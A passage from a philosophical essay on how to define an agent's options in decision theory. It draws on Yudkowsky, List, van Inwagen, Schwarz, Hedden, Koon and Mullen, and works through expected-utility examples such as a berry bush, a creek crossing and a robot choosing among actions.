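1. Algorithms of this kind are common. People work roughly this way, as do some other animals and much software for playing games or drawing up schedules. This suggests that the design is useful for something.
2. The obvious explanation of why it is useful fails. One might think that the agent faces several real options and that thinking hard gets it the best of them. But the agent is a physical system that goes through a single sequence of movements. We call some of these "examining alternatives" and others "acting", and it isn't clear why such a system should do better than a deterministic system built some other way.
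3. Real agents presumably don't use arbitrary labels. The "woulds" that a person works out when choosing a chess move have some property that makes them worth working out, and she could not say what it was.
4. If the agent is going to take one action, then asking what would happen if it took another means asking about something impossible. The designer needs a reading of "if" that doesn't lead the agent to predict that the laws of physics will break.

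Yudkowsky's account helps with the last of these, because the agent does not yet know which action is impossible. But this ignorance does not give the agent a method for reasoning from a false supposition, so the designer still has to supply one.

In discussing why the design is useful, Salamon imagines a designer who builds an agent called Joe to earn as much as possible for her. Salamon assumes that the world responds to what Joe does, and to what he would have done with other inputs, but not to his internal wiring. The designer can then either work out the best policy herself and give Joe a fixed table with an action for each input, or build the same calculation into Joe and let him run it. Both versions of Joe behave identically, so having him compare alternatives earns her nothing extra.

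Calculating during play has an advantage when the designer's computing power is limited. A chess program that searches during play can concentrate on the position it is in, while a designer who writes a table beforehand has to provide for positions that may never come up. If each side had thirty legal moves at every turn, two moves by each side could lead to 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of play. The advantage also depends on the assumption about wiring. Putting the calculation inside Joe might be a bad idea if the heat from his processor mattered as much as his actions did.

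This is a convincing reason to build agents that compare alternatives, even if the laws of physics fully determine what they choose, but it doesn't establish which alternatives they should compare. Joe's "woulds" come from his designer, who works out what would happen if she built him to follow one policy or another. In doing so, she already assumes that he can carry out those policies.

### Does a pebble have options?

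Some of Salamon's readers doubted that she had distinguished could/would/should algorithms from other systems. A planet follows the laws of motion, and it "could" have gone elsewhere if other bodies had had different masses. A pebble can be described as assigning zero utility to everything except what physics makes it do. On that description, the pebble has alternatives and picks the best one, so everything would count as a could/would/should algorithm.

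The reply was that a system considers alternatives only if some physical process inside it represents them and the values it gives them. An engineer can point to the part of a chess computer's memory that holds the moves it is comparing and their scores. Nobody has found such a process in a pebble, and the alternatives in the description above exist only in the mind of whoever came up with it.

One sceptic accepted this in principle and then asked what observations would show that a system had represented an alternative. A chess program might choose its moves by applying fixed rules to the board, such as moving the knight whenever a bishop stands on a certain square, without comparing any moves as it plays. But rules good enough to win would have to come from a great deal of earlier play or search, so they would contain the results of comparisons that something else had made. The sceptic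 thought human heuristics may be largely like this.

So the boundary is vague, but the robot clearly has a list, because we can read its three entries and their values in its memory. The bigger limitation is that we can use the reply to identify which systems have lists, but not which entries belong on them. If an engineer types in "walk through the wall", that entry is as physically real as "ring the bell".

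### Alternatives at the level of agents

Yudkowsky locates the alternatives in the agent's map of the world. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that they are real, but that we have to look for them at the right level of description. A physical state of the world specifies everything down to the particles. An *agential* state is a much coarser description of an agent and its surroundings, in the terms of our best theory of human behaviour. The physical state fixes the agential state, but many physical states can correspond to the same agential state.

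Suppose a hiker is standing undecided at a fork in a path, and only two physical states, a and b, could underlie this situation.

| Physical state at 9:00 | Agential state at 9:00 | Physical state at 9:01 | Agential state at 9:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | At the fork, undecided | c | Walking left |
| b | At the fork, undecided | d | Walking right |

List defines determinism as the condition that any two possible histories that match up to some time also match forever after. The physical histories meet this condition because a always leads to c and b always leads to d, but the agential histories don't, because they match up to 9:00 and then differ. An act is agentially possible for her if she performs it in at least one possible agential history that matches the actual one up to that moment. So at 9:00 she can go left or right.

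List defends the coarse description against the objection that it merely leaves out the facts that settle the matter. He argues that science is our best guide to what exists. Physicists accept electrons because their best theories need them. The best theories of human action are refined versions of decision theory, which represent people as having several options. Adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can change what the theory predicts. He concludes that we should take unchosen options as seriously as electrons, and not treat them as a convenient fiction.

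This does little for the robot, even if it helps with the hiker. List accepts that determinism at the *psychological* level would remove an agent's alternatives. He thinks this is unlikely to be true of people, whose beliefs and preferences do not fully determine what they choose. But if our description of the robot as an agent includes its credences, utilities and decision rule, that description alone implies that it will ring. We could make waiting an option again by leaving out the utilities, but we would need a reason to do so. Schwarz's test faced a similar difficulty over which desires may vary.

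### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists think that no change in the level of description can help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* says they hold that people would be wrong to think they have free will if the world proved to be deterministic. Their best-known argument comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whose *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) describes a judge who can stop an execution by raising his hand at a time T. The judge thinks it over calmly and does not raise it.

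Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, L all the laws of physics together, and P a complete description of the world at T. To *render a proposition false* is to bring about something that is enough to make it false. The argument then runs:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
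3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L entail P, he could have rendered the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered L false, since P₀ is true and concerns only a time before his birth.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

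Van Inwagen supports the sixth step by imagining a physicist who is able to build an accelerator that would send protons at twice the speed of light. Even if the physicist never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" is not a law of physics, because nobody is able to make a law false. Van Inwagen does not define "can". He holds that his premises are conceptual truths and that any analysis of "can" that conflicts with them, such as the conditional analysis, must therefore be wrong.

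Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, sort the traditional replies into two groups. Some compatibilists say that the judge was free to raise his hand, although the past would have been different if he had. Others say that he was free to raise it, although the laws of nature would have been different if he had. Neither group thinks that he could have changed the past or broken a law. Both replies are counterintuitive, because most people think that the past and the laws limit what anyone can do now.

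Cyr and Gilley argue that List's view has this drawback too, although he does not say so. They imagine a video game whose player believes that either of two states could come next. The code underlying the present state leads to the first. Different code would have looked the same on the screen but led to the second. A player who found this out, they say, would be right to conclude that the second state was never available. Likewise, if the hiker's physical state at 9:00 was in fact a, then b is irrelevant. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar result with a probabilistic model that covers both levels. In that model, determinism at the physical level implies that the agent cannot do otherwise at the agential level.

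The criticism is persuasive about List's hiker, but an option set needs something else. If the whole past and the laws are held fixed, waiting is as impossible for the robot as walking through the wall, and an engineer listing the robot's options needs to tell the two apart. Van Inwagen's description of the judge contains the kind of distinction she needs, because it specifies that he was unbound, uninjured and not paralysed. If determinism is true, the argument implies that this judge could not have raised his hand, just as a judge tied to his chair could not. But only the unbound judge would have raised his hand if he had decided to.

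Cyr and Gilley add that psychology and decision theory need only epistemic possibilities, which are those that somebody's knowledge leaves open. These resemble Yudkowsky's label, which again raises the question of whether a label is enough.

### When the label is wrong

In the barest form of the label account, "the robot could do A" means only that the robot's program considers A. A robot with a seized wheel would then be able to push forward as long as pushing was on its list of options. If it sent the command, failed to move and removed pushing from the list, it would lose the ability at that moment, whereas we would want to say it had discovered that the ability was already gone. A robot that had never noticed a bell would be unable to ring it until someone pointed it out.

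On this view an agent could never be wrong about its options, because an act would be an option if and only if the agent considered it. The agent also couldn't discover an option, because discovery means learning something that was already true, and no act would be an option until the agent considered it.

Yudkowsky's account does allow the "could" label to be wrong about a state that the agent hopes to reach through a series of actions. In another of his examples, someone has to cover one of three boards with dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring cells. If we colour the cells grey and yellow in the right pattern, every domino covers one cell of each colour. Only the third board has equal numbers of both, so the other two cannot be covered, and a person who spent an hour on the first board, convinced that they could cover it, would be mistaken. But the account has no similar check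 for the actions themselves, which get the label automatically. Yudkowsky remarks that if you couldn't throw the rock, you wouldn't be able to break the window, but he does not say what would make it false that you can throw it.

What is missing is a fact about control. An act belongs on the robot's list only if the robot would perform it if its program selected it. Salamon's definition hints at this when it requires the algorithm to trigger the winning action, since nothing in the robot can trigger a walk through a wall. With this added, the list can be wrong in two ways:

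| Act | On the list? | Would selecting it produce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Yes | Yes | A correct entry, though the program will not select it |
| Push forward, with a seized wheel | Yes | No | A false entry, which the robot can learn to remove |
| Ring a bell it has never noticed | No | Yes | An omission, which the robot can discover |
| Walk through the wall | No | No | A correct omission |

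In a footnote, List considers a similar condition, suggested by David Storrs-Fox: an agent can do something only if doing it is agentially possible and the agent would succeed by trying. This excludes outcomes that are consistent with the agent's present state but outside its control, such as drawing a red card from a face-down pack. List leaves the condition out for simplicity, but it is essential for defining an option set.

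An engineer can test for control without settling the dispute about free will. She stops the program just before it returns "ring", changes the answer to "wait", and checks whether the robot stays where it is. Then she does the same with "push forward" and sees that the wheel doesn't turn. An incompatibilist can accept both results, because changing the answer changed the machine's state, and the incompatibilist's claim was about what the robot could do given exactly the same past and laws. The list of options depends on a weaker condition, whether the robot's movements follow what its program selects.

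## Describing each option at the right level of detail

A walker comes across a bush one Sunday afternoon and wonders whether to try a berry. By Schwarz's test of ability, she can eat one. The bush is in fact a blueberry bush, so she would also be eating a blueberry, and eating something on a Sunday. Schwarz treats these as descriptions of one act. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, adopts the opposite convention, counting two acts when someone types the letter "t" by moving a finger, but he thinks the question of how to count acts has no predetermined answer. On either convention, the walker has to calculate an expected utility for some description of what she might do, and her ability to do it doesn't determine which description she should use.

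### Too much information and too little

Suppose she doesn't know what kind of bush it is. She has a credence of 0.3 that it is a tutsan, whose berries are poisonous. Eating a blueberry has a utility of 5, eating a tutsan berry −50, and eating nothing 0. She also has a cracker in her bag, and eating it has a utility of 2.

| Description | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Eat a blueberry | 5 |
| Eat a berry from this bush | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−50) = −11.5 |
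| Eat the cracker | 2 |
| Eat nothing | 0 |
| Eat something | Between −11.5 and 2, depending on what she expects to eat |

"Eat a blueberry" scores highest, but she would be foolish to eat a berry with a 30% chance of poisoning her. The score is calculated on the assumption that the berry is a blueberry, so the chance of poisoning doesn't affect it. This happens in both evidential and causal decision theory. The score would still be 5 if she were 99% sure that the bush was a tutsan. "Eat a berry from this bush" doesn't specify the kind of berry, so its score depends on her credence that the bush is a tutsan. It scores higher than eating nothing only if that credence is below 1/11.

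She is able to eat a blueberry and would enjoy it, but the description "eat a blueberry" includes a fact she doesn't know, as does "walk through the open door" on the robot's list.

"Eat something" has the opposite fault. It covers both the berry and the cracker, so its score depends on which she thinks she would eat. If she is 90% sure it would be the cracker, the score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−11.5) = 0.65. If "eat something" and "eat nothing" were the only entries on her list, she would be told to eat something, and she could do so by eating the berry. If she thought the two foods equally likely, the score would be −4.75, and she would go hungry even though she had a good cracker in her bag.

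### Lewis's partition

Under the general rule David Lewis proposed in *Causal decision theory* (1981), an agent's options must form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true in any possible situation. The agent must be able to make each option true at will, and must not be able to make any more detailed proposition true at will. This excludes "eat something", because the walker can make the more detailed "eat the cracker" true at will.

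Schwarz points out in *What are our options?* that Lewis doesn't explain what it is to make a proposition true "at will", or why the most detailed propositions of this kind should form a partition, which they often don't. In Schwarz's example, someone who can raise her hand can also make it true that she raises her hand *and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon*, because this longer proposition is true if she raises her hand and false if she doesn't. It is also more detailed, so by Lewis's rule the shorter one isn't an option. The same reasoning adds every other fact she can't control to each of her options. In a quiz where raising her hand is a bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, raising it would then look like a certain win, even if she was unsure whether he did.

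In the berry case, if we leave out the cracker, there are four possibilities:

| | Blueberry bush | Tutsan bush |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry | A₁ | A₂ |
| Leave it | A₃ | A₄ |

Since the bush is a blueberry bush, she can bring about A₁ or A₃. These are more detailed than "eat" and "leave", so Lewis's rule favours them. But they don't cover the right-hand column, and she can't make true any proposition that lies wholly within that column. No partition meets all of Lewis's requirements, so his definition gives her no options. Schwarz reaches this result in *What are our options? (again)* with the example of a man facing a button that may or may not be a light switch.

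Schwarz has tried two repairs. The first requires that an option not entail any fact outside the agent's control that she is not certain of. The second requires that the agent have "full control" over an option, meaning that for every non-trivial proposition that it entails and that she thinks possible, she can make that proposition true and can also make it false. Both exclude A₁, which entails that the bush is a blueberry bush. Schwarz later gave up the full-control version because it seemed to allow a strange pair of options. For the walker, these would be "eat if and only if it is a blueberry bush" and "eat if and only if it is a tutsan". She can make the first true by eating and the second true by leaving the berry alone. Having the first option would let her act as if she could tell the bushes apart. It can never lead to anything worse than 0 and may lead to 5, so it would be better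 than both eating and leaving.

Both repairs also seem to have a more basic problem. "Eat a berry" entails "she eats a berry or this is a blueberry bush". She can't make that "or" statement false, because the bush is a blueberry bush, and she isn't certain of the statement while she is still deciding. If we count every consequence of an option, both repairs therefore exclude eating a berry, and they exclude leaving it for the same reason. If we count only consequences about the bush alone, they allow eating and leaving, but they also allow the strange pair, since "eat if and only if it is a blueberry bush" implies nothing about the bush alone.

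### Ability, Cover and Maximality

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz starts from the acts an agent can perform and asks how her list of options should relate to them. He proposes three conditions, for which he claims intuitive appeal but no proof:

- *Ability*: a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true.
- *Cover*: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that, if she chose it, that thing would be true.
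- *Maximality*: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.

Requiring that the agent be able to take each option rules out entries like the robot's walk through the wall. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012) gives a more extreme example of what this requirement excludes: the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has very high expected utility.

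Cover prevents omissions like the robot's missing bell. Without it, the walker's list might leave out the cracker.

Maximality removes redundant options from the list. If someone can raise her left hand or her right hand, "raise a hand" shouldn't count as a further option. Including a redundant option is often harmless. In evidential decision theory, the value of a broad option is a weighted average of the values of the different ways of carrying it out, so if all of those ways are also listed, the broad option can't be better than the best of them. Sobel argued that this isn't guaranteed in causal decision theory. Even in evidential decision theory, the guarantee fails when a broad description covers something the agent can't choose.

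In an example from Schwarz, someone will be rewarded if she closes her eyes unintentionally and punished if she closes them intentionally. She has no way of making herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly plans to keep them open. Say the reward is worth 10, the punishment −10, and keeping her eyes open 0. Because she doesn't plan to close them, she thinks that if they do close, it will almost certainly be by accident. If her credence in an accident, given that they close, is 0.95, then "close my eyes" scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, which is higher than the score for keeping them open. But if she closed her eyes for that reason, she would be closing them intentionally and would be punished.

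If "close my eyes intentionally" is also on the list, Maximality solves the problem. That option entails "close my eyes", so Maximality removes the broader option, and the remaining options are worth −10 and 0. But if the list contains only "close my eyes" and "keep my eyes open", it meets all three conditions, because she can do either one, together they cover her available decisions, and neither entails the other. The theory still gives the wrong advice. In the berry case, "eat a blueberry" also meets all three conditions, as long as "eat a berry from this bush" isn't on the same list.

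We can picture the possible worlds as points on a map. Each act the agent can perform, specified in every respect, is a point or a very small region. Each option is a larger patch around one of these acts, which also includes other ways the world might be for all she knows. On Schwarz's view, every such act needs a patch, and the patches must not overlap. The three conditions don't determine how far each patch should extend, or in which direction.

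### Two kinds of certainty

The obvious complaint about "eat a blueberry" is that the walker doesn't know it is a blueberry. Schwarz considers two ways of turning this complaint into a condition on options:

- *Modal Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent is certain that she can make it true.
- *Deliberational Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision.

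"Certain" here means having a credence of 1, because ordinary belief is not enough. Suppose the walker believes the bush is a blueberry bush but has a credence of 0.01 that it is tutsan. If being poisoned has a utility of −1,000, eating a berry still has an expected utility of about −5, so a description that ignored the poison would mislead her.

J. H. Sobel was the most prominent defender of Modal Certainty. A natural argument for it is that decision theory should advise an agent from her own point of view, so it shouldn't rely on facts she is unaware of. Schwarz doubts that this requires certainty, because decision theory also relies on an agent's beliefs and desires, and she may be rational without being certain what those are.

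Deliberational Certainty draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that deciding gives us "knowledge without observation". Someone who knows she can raise her arm and decides to do so knows, without watching, that it will go up. In Schwarz's reading of Skyrms's models of deliberation, an agent who decides on an option becomes certain of it. On this basis, Deliberational Certainty rules out as an option anything that deciding couldn't make the agent certain of.

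Both conditions exclude "eat a blueberry" in the original case. To separate the conditions, Schwarz gives the agent two berries. The agent knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some available decision would lead her to eat the blueberry, because it is either the left-hand berry or the right-hand one, and she can take either. "Eat the blueberry" therefore satisfies Modal Certainty. But it fails Deliberational Certainty, because no decision could make her certain that she will eat the blueberry. With the utilities from before, "eat the blueberry" scores 5, while taking either berry scores −22.5 if she thinks each is equally likely to be the tutsan.

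This also handles the case of the face-down pack of cards. Even when the player can pick a red card by Schwarz's test, doing so isn't one of her subjective options, because deciding to take the top card wouldn't make her certain of its colour.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, responds to an earlier version of this argument. He argues that Modal Certainty can handle such cases if we read "can" conditionally. The agent isn't certain that she would eat the blueberry if she decided to, so "eat the blueberry" isn't an option. Mullen adds a case that he thinks only Modal Certainty gets right, in which an agent is certain that she can't even decide to pull a particular lever, although in fact she can. If she did decide to pull it, she could become certain that she had decided, so Deliberational Certainty would count "decide to pull the lever" as an option. Mullen thinks this is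 a mistake, because the option's expected utility would not reflect her doubts about whether she can make the decision. Schwarz replies that the conditional reading causes problems in other cases. Someone may have the option of intending to travel to Paris without being able to *intend to intend* it, but the conditional reading would also require her to be certain that if she intended to intend it, she would succeed.

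### The marksman

Whichever condition we choose, the agent must be certain of something about what she can or will do, and it's hard to find anything she could be certain of. Pollock imagines someone choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. She can only get to the film by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a strike. If the film is worth 10, the book 6 and a pointless wait at the bus stop 1, then "go to the film" scores 10, which assumes she gets there. But setting out for the film scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so she should stay at home. Pollock argues that we can't perform any ordinary action infallibly. Even "eat a berry from this bush" assumes that the walker's arm will work. Schwarz asks whether it would be rational to bet your life on any such proposition.

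The usual remedy is to weaken the description, for example to "try to go to the film". This is good enough for many purposes, and often we don't need to weaken the description at all. Schwarz thinks, for instance, that allowing for sudden paralysis would make no difference to whether the walker should eat the berry. But weakening the description gets harder when an agent has a great many options to tell apart.

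In Jeffrey's example, an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts his posture and the direction of the rifle to suit the wind and the quality of the weapon. His control is so fine that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of torque (turning force) in his joints. By Cover, each combination he can choose needs an option on the list that would lead to it. "Aim at the target" is far too broad, because it fits many postures, some of which give him a much better chance of hitting than others.

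Describing his options by their torques would distinguish them, but he doesn't know what the torques are. Suppose someone offers him a valuable prize for deciding on one exact combination of torques. If deciding on that combination, so described, were one of his options, he would be irrational not to win the prize. But he may have no way to tell which posture would win it, and being more rational wouldn't help.

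Schwarz argues that the marksman's goals and information explain how he aims as well as whether he does, and so rejects the idea that the marksman only chooses to aim and his body does the rest automatically. When the wind picks up, the marksman shifts the rifle because he wants to hit the target and thinks the wind will carry the bullet. He doesn't control every detail of the movement, but he controls much more than whether to aim. He needn't be thinking about any of it consciously, since on Schwarz's view decision theory doesn't describe what goes through people's minds.

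Jeffrey gives another example, which Mullen quotes. Someone is trying to comfort a woman whose cat has been killed. He can control his distance from her, his tone of voice and his expression, and he may sense that some combinations of these would comfort her and others would upset her. But he couldn't describe the combinations in any detail.

Mullen suggests that it may not take much to have beliefs about such fine differences. If the agent lacks them, the options could instead be described by their chances of success, such as "speak in a way that has a very good chance of comforting her" and "speak in a way that has a decent chance". This avoids mentioning decibels but has the same problem as "eat the blueberry". The first option will outrank the second for anyone who wants to comfort her, even someone with no idea how to do it. He may be certain that some way of speaking would probably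 help, but deciding to speak in that way wouldn't make him certain that he was doing so.

An option's description must be weak enough to leave open everything the agent is unsure of, and strong enough to distinguish the act from every other act she could choose. "Eat a berry from this bush" is adequate for the walker, but the marksman seems to have no ordinary description of each posture that does both. Schwarz concludes that options can't be ordinary descriptions, and instead represents them by primitive labels for the internal states that start each act.

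## Allowing for agents who are wrong about what they can do

Hedden argues that an agent's options can't simply be the acts she is able to perform. In Hedden's example, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek that would reach halfway up her thighs. She seriously doubts that she can ford it, although in fact she can. She could also head upstream to look for an easier crossing, or go home.

Suppose getting across has a utility of 10, falling in −20, going upstream 6 and going home 2. Jane's credence that she can cross is 0.5, and she expects to fall in if she tries and can't.

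| Description | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Ford the creek | 10 |
| Try to ford the creek | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 |
| Go upstream | 6 |
| Go home | 2 |

Like "eat a blueberry", "ford the creek" scores too high because it assumes what the agent is unsure of. The score for trying includes the chance of falling in and is the lowest of the four. If p is her credence that she can cross, trying is better than going upstream only if 10p − 20(1 − p) > 6, so p must be above about 0.87.

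But unlike the walker, who was unsure about a bush, Jane is unsure about what she herself can do. Replacing "ford" with "try to ford" gives her good advice as long as she is sure she can at least try.

### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden is interested in what someone ought to do in light of her own beliefs, including false ones. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think that some pills are painkillers, then in this sense you ought to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden expects this "ought" to guide agents, to settle when they deserve rational criticism, and to predict what they will do if they are rational. He argues that every option must therefore meet three requirements:

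- *Ability*: the agent is able to do it.
- *Belief*: the agent believes that she is able to do it.
- *Same mind*: anyone with the same beliefs and desires has it as an option too.

The case for the ability requirement is that a theory would guide Jane badly if it required her to do something she couldn't do. It would also be unfair to criticise her for not doing it, and a mistake to predict that she would.

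Under the belief requirement, fording the creek is not one of Jane's options. It has the highest expected utility of the things she is able to do, but given her doubts, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying out of the water.

However, belief seems too weak for this purpose, as it was for the walker. If Jane's credence rose to 0.8, she might count as believing that she could cross, and "ford the creek" would return to her list with a score of 10, although trying would be worth only 4. Mullen therefore requires certainty. According to Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020), Hedden later gave up the belief requirement because he could not answer the objection that decision theory can't accommodate uncertainty about one's options.

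Hedden supports the same-mind requirement with the case of Twin Jane, who has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires and faces a creek of her own, but can't ford it. If options were just abilities, then with the numbers above Jane ought to ford and Twin Jane ought to go upstream, but neither could work out which applied to her. If both went upstream, only Jane would deserve criticism, although they had thought and done the same things. We would also have to predict that two people in the same state of mind would immediately do different things, and Hedden thinks that at least one of them would then not be fully in control of her actions.

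Mullen is not convinced by the argument about prediction. He points out that two agents could have different wiring between their minds and their movements, so that the same mental state leads to a different act in each. Both might still be in control, since each might consistently perform her own act whenever she was in that state.

### Options as decisions

Hedden considers three simpler accounts of options and finds that each fails at least one of his requirements.

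| An agent's options are the acts she... | Ability | Belief | Same mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| is able to perform | Met | Not met | Not met |
| believes she is able to perform | Not met | Met | Met |
| knows she is able to perform | Met | Met | Not met |

Defining an agent's options as the actions she knows she can perform, which may seem a natural compromise, can give different options to agents with the same beliefs and desires. If Jane knows that she can cross and Twin Jane falsely believes that she can, only Jane has fording as an option.

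Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make. More exactly, they are a set of propositions of the form "S decides at time t to do A". S must be able to make each one true, no two can be true together, and the set must include every proposition of this kind that is incompatible with all its other members. He reads "decides" as "decides only", so deciding to go upstream is a different option from deciding to go upstream and look for a bridge.

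For Jane, deciding to ford the creek is worth about −5, because she may decide to ford it and then fall in. If she expects to carry out her other decisions, deciding to go upstream is worth 6 and deciding to go home is worth 2. Both she and Twin Jane ought to decide to go upstream.

Similar proposals go back at least to J. H. Sobel in 1971, and Schwarz also lists Paul Weirich (1983) and James Joyce (1999) among those who treat options as inner acts of trying, intending or deciding. He uses an example to explain the appeal. Suppose you have a credence of 0.01 that your arms have just become paralysed, paralysis has a utility of −1,000, and raising your arms would achieve nothing. "Raise my arms" has an expected utility of 0, because you can't do it if you are paralysed. "Don't raise my arms" has an expected utility of −10 or less, because it leaves paralysis possible. You would apparently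 have a good reason to raise your arms, but the fear of paralysis is no reason to do so. "Decide to raise my arms" avoids the problem, since a paralysed person can make that decision too.

Decisions can also matter in themselves. Weirich points to decisions about the future, which immediately produce an intention rather than a movement. Sometimes the best reason to make a decision is to stop worrying. Hedden gives an example similar to the reward for closing one's eyes by accident. Someone would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away, not those who oversleep, so the option "decide to stay at home" scores badly, as it should.

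For this account to meet the same-mind requirement, an agent's mental state must settle which decisions she is able to make. Hedden argues that it does on any attractive theory of decisions. On a view he takes from Michael Bratman, you can decide to do something unless you believe that the decision would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this. Someone offers you a large sum to decide now that you will later drink a toxin that would make you briefly ill, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. You know that you would change your mind once you had the money, so it seems you can't make the decision. Other views require you to believe that the decision would be effective, or hold that a deep enough aversion to murder makes you unable to decide to commit it. On all these views, your beliefs and desires settle which decisions you can make.

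### Demons, angels and imps

Some obstacles to deciding lie outside the mind. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides as Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done otherwise. The case is a problem for Hedden because Black makes Jones unable to decide otherwise, and Black is not part of Jones's beliefs or desires.

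In 2012, Hedden replied that if a demon is waiting to stop someone from making a certain decision, the demands of rationality don't apply to that person. Suppose the demon would prevent the decision that looks best to you. Then there is no decision you ought to make, because you can't make that one and the others look worse. The most Hedden can say is that you ought to be about to make the best decision, at which point the demon would strike you down.

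Mullen objected that this exempts too many people. A demon might be ready to block only a decision that looks inferior, in which case the agent could still make the best one and surely ought to. Koon makes the same point with a man who has saved some money and seems to have three options. From best to worst, he can decide to invest it, to spend it on lottery tickets, or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel who cares about his health but not his finances would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He doesn't want to die, but he has a gambling problem, so he buys the tickets and the angel does nothing. It seems absurd that an angel he doesn't know about should excuse him for not investing.

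Koon reports that Hedden's 2015 book narrowed the exemption to people whom a demon would stop from choosing the option that looks best to them. The man with the angel is no longer exempt, since he could have decided to invest. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who enjoys frustrating attempts at self-improvement. If the man is inclined to invest, the imp intervenes and leaves him with the tickets and the woodchipper. On Hedden's revised view, there is nothing the man ought to do, so he does nothing irrational by jumping into the woodchipper.

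Hedden could perhaps fault someone who jumps for not having been about to invest. But this wouldn't explain why jumping is so much worse than buying the tickets, because someone who buys them without any interference has the same fault.

Koon's own view is that an intervener removes only the options that would trigger the intervention, and that the agent ought to choose the best of those that remain. Mullen has a different rule, on which an agent ought to do as much as she can of the option that looks best to her. If Jane's best option were to ford the creek and she could only get as far as trying, she ought to try. If she couldn't even decide to, there would be nothing she ought to do. Assuming that the man is certain he can make all three decisions, the four rules give these results:

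| Case | Exempt anyone an intervener might stop | Exempt only those whose best apparent option the intervener would stop | Do as much as possible of the best apparent option | Choose the best remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel; he buys tickets | No verdict | He should have invested | He should have invested | He should have invested |
| Imp; he buys tickets | No verdict | No verdict | Nothing he ought to do | He did what he should |
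| Imp; he jumps | No verdict | No verdict | Nothing he ought to do | He should have bought tickets |

Only Koon's rule implies that the jump is open to criticism, which counts strongly in its favour. But it also implies that a man who freely buys the tickets while believing he could have invested does what he ought to do. Koon admits that this is an unhappy result. He suggests that we might still blame the man if we adopt an account of blame that doesn't depend on what people are able to do, but then someone could deserve blame for doing what he ought to do.

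Agents can be wrong about their own decisions even when nothing supernatural is involved. Mullen mentions smokers who are certain they can decide to quit but are too addicted to do so, and people who find an act so abhorrent that they can't decide to perform it.

### The duplicate who dies in the next instant

In the angel and imp cases, someone is interfering with the agent. Koon's main argument needs only the possibility that someone just like the agent is about to die. He first relaxes the same-mind requirement to help Hedden. An agent's options may now depend on everything in her internal mental state, and not just on her beliefs and desires. The argument then runs as follows, leaving aside time travellers and beings with godlike powers:

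1. For any agent at any time, there could be a mental duplicate of her who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. Such a duplicate can't exercise any of the options that she appears to have at that time.
3. By the ability requirement, a duplicate who can't exercise any of her apparent options has no options.
4. So for any agent at any time, there could be a mental duplicate with no options.
5. By the same-mind requirement, an agent has no options if she could have a mental duplicate with none.
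6. So nobody ever has any options.

The opening premise is hard to deny. Whatever Jane's mental state as she stands by the creek, someone else could be in the same state and about to be struck by lightning. The lightning need not be real, because the same-mind requirement covers every possible agent in that mental state.

Hedden has suggested that knowledge might count as part of an agent's mental state. That could block the premise, since someone who is about to die can't know that she will be alive in a minute, while Jane perhaps can. Koon replies that this would make the requirement trivial. Whether someone knows that nothing travels faster than light depends on the whole history of the universe. If her mental state includes such knowledge, the requirement that it settle her options means little more than that everything in the world settles them.

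Koon thinks only one other premise is open to serious challenge in its own right, the claim that the duplicate can't exercise an option. He defends it by pointing out that every option involves doing something, even if only forming an intention, and that this takes time. A person who has an option at a given moment can affect only how things are after that moment, and the duplicate doesn't exist after it.

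Hedden's work on a different question contains a possible response. He holds that ideally rational agents would not need time to meet the demands of rationality, and that people need it only because they fall short of the ideal. Koon replies that the argument implies that anyone who needs time to decide, including every human being, has no options, and that it isn't about imperfect rationality.

The remaining possibility is to reject one of the two requirements. Koon keeps the ability requirement because without it decision theory would require agents to do the impossible. It would also imply that anyone who died suddenly was to blame for failing to carry out her best option after her death. He therefore rejects the same-mind requirement and concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside her.

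Mullen's account, published two years earlier, locates an agent's options in her mind. Her options are the decisions she is certain she can make, plus some further options for cases where she is unsure. The dying duplicate therefore has the same options as Jane, but she lacks the time to exercise them, so there is nothing she ought to do. Although this allows someone to have options without being able to exercise any of them, it never requires the impossible, because the rule requires only as much of the best option as the agent can manage. The account therefore escapes Koon's argument, but it still gives no grounds for criticising the man who jumps into the woodchipper.

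One could also say that the duplicate keeps a *general* ability to decide, as a tennis player miles from a court keeps the general ability to play. But an option requires specific ability, which the duplicate lacks.

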